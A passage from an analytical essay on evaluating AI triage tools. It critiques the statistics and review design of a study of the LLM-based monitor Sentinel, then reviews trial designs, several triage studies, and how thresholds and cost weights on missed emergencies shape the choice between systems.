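| Nurse practitioner 3 | 143 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| All | 895 | 24 of 40 (60.0%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 107 of 154 (69.5%) | 140 of 154 (90.9%) |

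Sentinel beat every clinician on emergencies, but nurse practitioner 2 did slightly better than Sentinel on actionable readings. The paper's repeated claim that Sentinel beat every clinician on both measures is therefore incorrect.

The 895 comparisons come from only 467 readings. All three clinicians agreed on 214 readings, and each of these counts three times because the remaining two agree whoever is left out. The clinicians split two to one on the other 253, and each of these counts once because the remaining two agree only when the dissenter is left out. The total is 3 × 214 + 253 = 895, which is also the number of agreeing pairs.

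The emergencies work the same way. If *u* of the 24 were unanimous and *s* were split, then

*u* + *s* = 24 and 3*u* + *s* = 40

so *u* = 8 and *s* = 16. The clinicians' 24 successes are the eight unanimous emergencies counted three times each, and their 16 failures are the 16 lone dissenters. Their 60% is just another way of writing how often they were unanimous about an emergency. Sentinel found all eight unanimous emergencies and 15 of the 16 split ones.

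The comparison is a fair test of whether Sentinel is interchangeable with the clinicians, even though a clinician can fail only on a split reading. A reading enters the comparison whenever two of the clinicians agree, regardless of how the third clinician or Sentinel answered. If Sentinel were interchangeable, it would match the agreeing pair as often as the third clinician does.

The result rests on less evidence than 40 cases would suggest, because Sentinel and the clinicians tied on the eight unanimous emergencies. The evidence comes from the 15 readings that Sentinel and two clinicians rated "emergency" and one clinician did not. If Sentinel were interchangeable with the clinicians, it would be the lone dissenter on about a quarter of the readings where exactly one of the four raters did not choose "emergency", but it never was. The probability of that is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%, if the readings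 are independent, though they are not quite independent because some patients contributed several. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but still a possible one.

The test detects a difference between Sentinel and the clinicians, which may not reflect better judgement. "Emergency" is the top level, so all 16 dissenters had chosen something lower, and a program that called every reading an emergency would have scored 40 out of 40. Sentinel chose "emergency" for 12.6% of readings, toward the upper end of the clinicians' range. Its reasoning on one reading cites a tie-break rule that favours "emergency" if an immediate risk is uncertain but possible. That rule reflects a decision about how much risk to accept, and a clinician who followed it would also have found more emergencies.

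Nurse practitioner 2's ratings show how much depends on where a rater draws that border. This clinician recognised 20 of 21 actionable readings but called only one of eight emergencies an emergency, usually labelling them "urgent" instead. This clinician accounts for seven of the 15 emergencies by which Sentinel leads. The other five clinicians together found 23 of 32 emergencies, or 72%.

A fairer picture needs the errors in both directions. Over all 895 comparisons, the published rates work out as follows.

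| | Same level as the other two | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 642 (71.7%) | 146 (16.3%) | 107 (12.0%) |
| Sentinel | 676 (75.5%) | 169 (18.9%) | 50 (5.6%) |

This seems to me the best evidence in Sentinel's favour, better than the 97.5%. Sentinel under-triaged less than half as often as the clinicians and over-triaged only a little more often. The majority supported 41% of Sentinel's emergency calls, but we can't compare that with the clinicians' rates because the leave-one-out results don't include how many of each clinician's emergency calls the other two supported.

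Unanimous readings count three times in one set of totals and once in the other, so subtracting one set from the other also separates Sentinel's clear cases from its contested ones.

| | Readings | Sentinel agreed | More urgent | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians unanimous | 214 | 176 (82%) | 32 | 6 |
| Clinicians split two to one | 253 | 148 (58%) | 73 | 32 |

So in 38 of its 143 disagreements with the majority, Sentinel disagreed with all three clinicians. In six of these, it chose a less urgent level than any of them did. By the same arithmetic, one of the six was a reading that all three called urgent and Sentinel put in the bottom two levels. A search for dangerous mistakes would start with that reading.

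### The 17 re-judged readings

The researchers began by sending two physicians the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. They argue that one-level differences fall within the normal variation between clinicians, and that a wrong escalation would matter most where the gap was widest.

The general objection to re-judging only disputes is that it can raise a system's score but not lower it, and this applies with some force here. The physicians saw 17 of the 105 over-triaged readings and none of the 38 under-triaged ones. Only two of those 38 were off by two levels or more, so a rule that treated both directions alike would have given the physicians just two more readings to review. The argument about one-level differences also omits that "monitor" and "urgent" are adjacent levels on opposite sides of the line for action. Of the 52 false alarms, 35 crossed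 that line by one level, and nobody re-judged them.

The two physicians worked separately at first and then settled their differences in discussion.

| Physician's level | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's level or higher ("justified") | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Above the majority, below Sentinel ("debatable") | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| The majority's level ("true overtriage") | 2 | 1 | 0 |

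The paper reports that the physicians validated Sentinel's escalation in 88 to 94% of cases, and in 100% after discussion. These percentages add the first two rows together, so they can count a reading in Sentinel's favour even when the physician's rating was closer to the majority's. For example, if the majority chose "not an issue", the physician "monitor" and Sentinel "emergency", the physician would be one level from the majority and two from Sentinel. Sentinel over-triaged 10 of the 17 readings when judged against the first physician's ratings, and 6 when judged against the second's. Its rating was therefore right or not urgent enough in 41% and 65% of readings, respectively. With only 17 readings, these two percentages could easily be off by 20 points.

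The physicians could also see Sentinel's full reasoning and the original clinicians' votes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, uses "endorsement" for cases where a clinician sees the machine's verdict and doesn't object, and "measurement" for cases where the clinician answers without seeing it. Some of that study's questions made no sense without the verdict, so clinicians had to see it. But a physician can assign a triage level without knowing Sentinel's, so AnsibleHealth could have collected measurements.

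Experiments with wrong advice suggest this matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT on six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Neither experiment shows how many of the 17 verdicts would have changed, and physicians asked to check a machine may be more sceptical than physicians asked to make a diagnosis.

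Some of the 17 look like real oversights by the clinicians. One was a weight of 72.05 kg, which the majority called "not an issue". The patient was 87, took diuretics, had swollen legs and had left hospital the day before. She had gained around five kilograms in about two days, and her oxygen level was below her usual range. Sentinel rated the reading urgent. One physician agreed and the other chose "emergency". Rapid weight gain in such a patient is a recognised sign of fluid retention, and anyone can check it in the record, so it is hard to attribute the physicians' verdicts to persuasive prose. Other escalations were weaker. The researchers found that Sentinel sometimes raised the urgency of a normal reading, such as a blood pressure of 121/75, because earlier readings had swung widely.

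The researchers had two language models sort all 105 disagreements into types. The largest groups were big swings in blood pressure (25 readings) and trends that worsened over several days (20). About 15 involved patients whom no clinician had contacted for weeks. The models did not decide who was right, and one of them was Claude Opus 4.6, the model Sentinel uses, so the sorting describes Sentinel's reasons more than it tests them.

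### If the majority is wrong

The researchers respond to much of this by arguing that the majority is itself an unreliable reference. They say that Sentinel may lose points for being more thorough than the clinicians, which they call a paradox, and that the measured over-triage therefore probably overstates its real errors. The majority had put nine of the 17 readings in the lowest level, but neither physician put any there. The researchers conclude that the clinicians systematically underrated these readings.

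They may be right about that, but then the clinicians' judgement is also a weaker basis for the figures that favour Sentinel. The paper accepts the majority's judgement when it reports 95.8% sensitivity for emergencies, but questions it when it reports 22.5% over-triage. If a majority can miss nine readings that deserved attention, it can also miss others that Sentinel missed, and those count as correct answers. The 324 agreements would therefore have needed the same scrutiny as the disputes.

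The researchers acknowledge several limits. The study measured agreement and consistency, not patient outcomes, covered one language model and one organisation, and didn't break results down by age, sex or race. They also note that the clinicians read a prepared summary while Sentinel searched the record itself, which could explain part of the gap. I think the clinicians' seven-second ratings could explain some of it too. Sentinel may have read the file better than these clinicians did, which would be valuable in a service where nobody has time to read it, but it might not beat a clinician who spent five minutes on the same file.

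AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and its founder and chief executive conceived the study, designed the system and helped write the paper. The six clinicians are co-authors. The data and the system are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis with a different reference. These facts make the choices of which readings to re-judge and what to count as support more important than they would be in an independent study. They don't make the numbers wrong, and the paper publishes enough numbers to support most of the criticisms above.

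### A design that would answer the objections

Most of the remedies would take little effort. Physicians with no tie to the company could re-judge all 143 disagreements, in both directions, mixed with a random 100 of the 324 agreements. They would see what was known when each reading arrived, but not Sentinel's answer, its reasoning or the earlier votes. At five minutes per reading, this would take each physician about 20 hours. They could then see Sentinel's reasoning and rate each reading again. Blind rating is ordinary practice elsewhere. For example, in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three pathologists graded the slides without access to the AI's output.

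*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 46 alerts from another monitoring agent, this one for intensive care. Some of these alerts had failed to match any event in the automatic scoring. The study paired each alert time with the time at which treatment actually began. Three physicians rated both times without being told which was which, using only the records available up to each one, and judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate. The blinding was imperfect because the two times appeared in chronological order and the alert usually came first. The sample was also drawn from alerts, so it could not reveal emergencies that the agent had missed. Even so, the physicians could not simply defer to the agent's argument.

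Sentinel's evaluation would also need more emergencies. Estimating a sensitivity of about 95% to within five percentage points takes roughly 73 emergencies, or about 1,500 readings at the rate in this sample. The clinicians should also work under the same tie-break rule as Sentinel, so that the comparison separates judgement from caution. If their emergency sensitivity then rose from 60% to 90%, most of Sentinel's lead would have come from the tie-break rule in its instructions.

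For safety, AnsibleHealth passed every reading that a reviewing clinician rated urgent or emergency to its clinical team for evaluation. The team's findings, if recorded, could help show whether those ratings were justified, but they would not cover the 26 readings that only Sentinel flagged. The researchers instead plan a prospective study comparing patients monitored by Sentinel, with and without its recommendations, against earlier patients. They also plan to repeat the evaluation with other language models. Neither study seems to have been published by early December 2026.

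## Testing a triage system by its effects on care

The study that AnsibleHealth plans for Sentinel would compare groups of patients instead of asking whether each reading got the right level. Testers can do the same with any triage system. They use it for some patients and not for others, then compare what happens to the two groups, such as how many die or how long they wait for treatment. If *Y* is the outcome, the effect of the system is

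average *Y* with the system − average *Y* without it

A trial can test a triage system without establishing how urgent any one patient was. We can't observe how the man with chest pain would have fared with different care, but a large enough trial can show whether more men like him survive when nurses use the system. If testers label individual patients by their later outcomes, they can mistake urgent patients for non-urgent ones because prompt treatment helped them recover. When testers compare groups instead, the deaths that prompt treatment prevents count in the system's favour.

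### Ways to make the comparison

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised by patient | Effect on the patients whose nurse gets the advice | The two groups share a queue and the same nurses |
| Randomised by shift or day | Effect on everyone in the department | One shift inherits the last one's queue |
| Randomised by site | Effect of changing a whole hospital's routine | Needs many hospitals |
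| Before-and-after | Whether care changed when the system arrived | Other things changed too |
| Silent running, with the output hidden from staff | Whether the system works on live data, and how often it would raise an alarm | Cannot show any effect on care |

Randomising by patient, usually the strongest design in medicine, is flawed in triage because patients in a waiting room compete for the same doctors. If a system gets its own patients seen ten minutes sooner by making the other group wait ten minutes longer, the trial would report a benefit of 20 minutes, although the average wait in the department had not changed. Randomising whole shifts avoids most of this bias.

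Randomising by site also avoids it, but patients at one hospital share its staff, beds and habits, so their outcomes are correlated. By the formula used earlier for correlated raters, 1,000 patients at one hospital with a correlation of 0.01 provide as much information as 91 independent patients. Recruiting another hospital therefore adds more information than recruiting another thousand patients at the first.

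Running a triage system silently is a sensible first step because it puts no patient at risk. A study at Mount Sinai in New York came close to this. Nurses recorded at triage whether they expected each patient to be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's. The study covered nearly 50,000 visits and more than 500 nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Epocrates reports that the model identified 70.8% of admissions and the nurses 64.8%, and that adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. The study was not designed to test whether earlier predictions would get anyone a bed sooner.

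### An AI aid for emergency nurses

The best-known evaluation of AI triage in use is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025). It evaluated the Johns Hopkins tool, which recommended a triage level that nurses were free to accept or reject. Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the study compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after at each one.

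Most of the figures come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a later economic analysis of the same data. The detection rates are as cited in *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026). The counts for levels 1 and 2 follow by subtraction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
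| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical illness detected at triage | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put almost exactly the same number of patients in the top two levels as before, so they did not improve detection by escalating more people. The big change was in levels 4 and 5, which gained 12,366 patients. Visits rose by only 7,840, so even if every additional visit was for a minor complaint, nurses must also have given some kinds of patient a lower priority than before. These patients could use fast-track areas, which probably explains part of the shorter stay. Stays were 15.6 minutes shorter after adjustment for other differences between the periods. Patients also reached their first care area sooner, according to the passages quoted in Jikguard's *What if AI ran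 ER triage?* (2025).

The design makes it hard to attribute all of this to the tool. If the first and last departments started in May 2021 and April 2023, their "before" periods ran mostly through winter and their "after" periods mostly through summer. Staggered starts help separate a tool's effect from seasonal changes only if they fall at different times of year. The first "before" period also included a pandemic winter. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge seasonal confounding, and their adjustment may have removed some of it.

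They also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. This matters most for patients in levels 4 and 5, because a shorter stay is a gain only if they were well enough to go home. Several of the researchers have a financial interest in the results. Levin and colleagues disclose that Levin and Jeremiah Hinson receive royalties from the tool and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which owns Radiometer, the company that sells it. They also disclose that Taylor has received research funding from another Danaher subsidiary.

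### What symptom-checker users planned and what they did

A symptom checker affects care only if people act on its advice. Cotte and colleagues studied whether people do so in Portugal's largest private hospital network, whose app includes a symptom checker from the company Ada Health. Users said what care they planned to seek, answered the symptom checker's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The researchers then checked the network's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed the people who had none.

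They enrolled 1,470 adults and learned what 721 of them did. For 717 they also knew the original plan.

| | Planned before using the app | Actual care |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | – |

Emergency use was more than half again as high as people had planned. Of the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department, 37 went elsewhere, but 93 people who had not planned an emergency visit made one. The paper emphasises the 37, and its discussion refers to reduced emergency visits. The increase isn't necessarily a failure, since physicians judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had originally planned something else.

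The study had no control group, so we can't know what these people would have done without the app. Some will have got worse over two weeks and others better. The sample is also narrow, because most of the more than 16,000 people who completed the symptom checker dropped out before enrolment, which required sharing their report with the hospital network.

The researchers still needed a panel to judge whether care had improved. Without knowing the app's advice or the users' plans, three physicians decided which kind of care each non-emergency patient should have had. The share of users planning appropriate care rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% after they read the app's report, but 64.4% ended up in appropriate care. In between, the app showed them appointments they could book, so convenient booking may have improved care more than the triage advice did. Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that they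 can't separate the two effects.

The safety results are reassuring but limited. Of the 207 people who chose less urgent care than they had planned, five (2.4%) later needed an emergency department, while 13 of the 132 (9.8%) who went straight to one had to return. The second group was probably sicker to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence that the advice was safe. The network's records also omit admissions to public hospitals, where many patients go to avoid a large deposit.

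### Randomised trials

Trials are still scarce. Ashour and El-Banna searched for studies published up to the end of 2025 and included 27. Only one was a randomised trial, which dates from 2014 and tested remote triage, not AI.

A British trial published in March 2026 shows why faster triage may not lead to faster care. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues tested software that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can read them first. According to its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, the trial randomised days, making the software's flags available immediately on some days and only later on others. It included 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, according to UHB's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

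On the days with immediate flags, radiologists reported X-rays sooner. But *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (ReachMD, 2026) reports that the median time to a CT scan, the next step towards a diagnosis, was 53 days in both groups, and that cancer diagnoses came no earlier. The hospitals had changed nothing else about the route to diagnosis, so patients whose X-rays were reported sooner only joined the next queue sooner. A test of accuracy could not have revealed this. Similarly, a better triage system might not speed up care in an emergency department where patients wait mainly for beds.

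Reporting that patients were randomised is not enough either. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, reports that 18,000 patients in Istanbul were divided equally between an AI tool, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester system, and that the odds of death in the department were 61% lower with the AI tool than with Manchester. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally ill on arrival. Yet 20.0% of the Manchester patients were in the "poor" risk category, which the study defines by vital signs and symptoms, against 9.9% of the AI tool's patients. With 6,000 people in each group, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide. Either the Manchester patients were sicker or the method of triage influenced the risk category. The article also describes the study as observational, and the study excluded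 unstable patients, for whom triage matters most. Its result is not good evidence that the AI tool saves lives.

### Why a risk score needs a threshold

Most AI triage studies still report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks patients. Ashour and El-Banna's review pooled four studies and found an AUC of 0.874, but the studies differed so much that the AUC in a new hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. Only one of the 14 prediction-model studies in the review had a low overall risk of bias.

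The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) averages over all thresholds, including ones no hospital would use, so a hospital can't use it to choose one. The next table shows three thresholds for a single model with an AUC of 0.874. It is based on 10,000 hypothetical visits, 500 of them by critically ill patients, with risk scores that follow bell curves of the same width for critically ill patients and for everyone else.

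| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63% | 90% | 184 | 950 |
| Middle | 78% | 80% | 109 | 1,900 |
| Low | 91% | 60% | 43 | 3,800 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 75 more critically ill patients but adds 950 false escalations, or about 13 for each additional patient found. Lowering it again adds about 29 for each. The model ranks patients equally well in all three rows, so its AUC can't show whether finding one more patient is worth 13 or 29 false escalations.

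### Putting a weight on a missed emergency

A hospital can make this choice explicit by giving each kind of error a weight:

expected cost = (missed cases × weight of a miss) + (false escalations × weight of a false escalation)

The weights don't have to be in money. If a false escalation has a weight of 1, the weight of a miss is the number of false escalations a hospital would accept to avoid one miss. Two hypothetical systems, each tested on 10,000 visits, show how much this weight matters.

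| | Missed | False escalations | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 300 | 500 | 1,300 |
| System B | 10 | 500 | 600 | 1,000 |

The two systems tie when a miss is given a weight of 20, because B's ten fewer misses then offset its 200 extra false escalations. System A is better at lower weights, such as 10, and system B at higher ones, such as 50. Two hospitals that weight misses differently could therefore agree on the test results and still be right to buy different systems.

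The same weight determines the threshold. If a patient's risk of critical illness is *p* and a miss counts as *k* false escalations, escalating is worthwhile when *pk* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

For a weight of 10 the threshold is 9%, and for a weight of 50 it is 2%. In the earlier example, 3% of the men with chest pain were having heart attacks, so all of them would wait under a weight of 10 and go ahead under a weight of 50. The two nurses who accepted the same odds but chose different levels disagreed about this weight. The Yale tool also uses thresholds to turn predicted risks into levels, so whoever set them chose a weight, knowingly or not. The formula works only if the predicted risks are accurate, and Ashour and El-Banna found that researchers often fail to check this.

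Ashour and El-Banna estimated in an exploratory model that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 visits. That is about one to ten extra false escalations for each miss avoided, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. If the estimates are right, anyone who considers a miss more than ten times as bad as a false escalation would favour the AI systems throughout this range. The researchers calculated the estimates from reported sensitivities and specificities and assumed rates of illness, and nobody has observed these effects in a hospital.

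A fixed weight is a simplification, because a false escalation does little harm in an empty department but may delay care for someone with a stroke in a crowded one. The estimated value also depends on whose costs are counted. Levin and colleagues valued the changes at Yale at $12.6 million using the hospitals' own cost structure, in which most costs stay fixed as visits rise, and at $0.9 million using an average cost for every visit.

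Trials don't remove the value judgement either. If a system slightly reduced deaths but lengthened everyone else's wait by half an hour, a perfect trial would measure both effects, and the hospital would still have to decide whether the reduction in deaths justified the longer waits.

### Rare harms, new versions and hidden losers

Serious harm from triage is rare, so trials have to be very large to detect it. If triage mistakes seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and a new system halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised shifts or hospitals. *Evaluation of AI tools for triage and risk stratification in emergency medicine*, a 2025 trial, had 150 patients in each group. At a rate of one in 1,000, most likely none of them would have been seriously harmed by a triage mistake.

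Large trials also take years. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether risk scores help Swedish dispatchers choose between callers when ambulances run short. The trial ran from February 2021 to November 2024 with 2,499 patients, according to DecenTrialz's page of the same title, and the results appeared in March 2026. Developers of language models may release several new versions in a year. A hospital could rerun a fixed set of written cases after each update and treat the old trial as relevant only while the new version gives nearly the same answers.

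A trial measures the system together with the people who use it, and they may ignore it or trust it too much. In the Yale study, nurses who often agreed with the tool detected critical illness better than the tool alone, while nurses who rarely agreed did worse than the tool. In a passage quoted by Jikguard, Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have been better nurses who could tell when the tool was right, so the result may not mean that nurses should follow it more. Randomly showing or hiding the advice would help settle the question. Patients ignore advice as well. In the Portuguese study, the app told one person with pneumonia and another with a suspected broken wrist to seek emergency care, and both went elsewhere.

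An overall improvement can also hide harm to a smaller group of patients. Suppose a trial has 100,000 patients in each arm, 10,000 of them over 80. The new system reduces deaths among younger patients from 600 to 400, but it overlooks infections without fever, and deaths among the over-80s rise from 100 to 180. Overall deaths fall by 17%, so the trial appears successful unless the researchers analyse the over-80s separately. They would have to plan that analysis in advance and recruit enough patients over 80, since in a trial a tenth of the size, a difference of 18 deaths against 10 could easily be chance.
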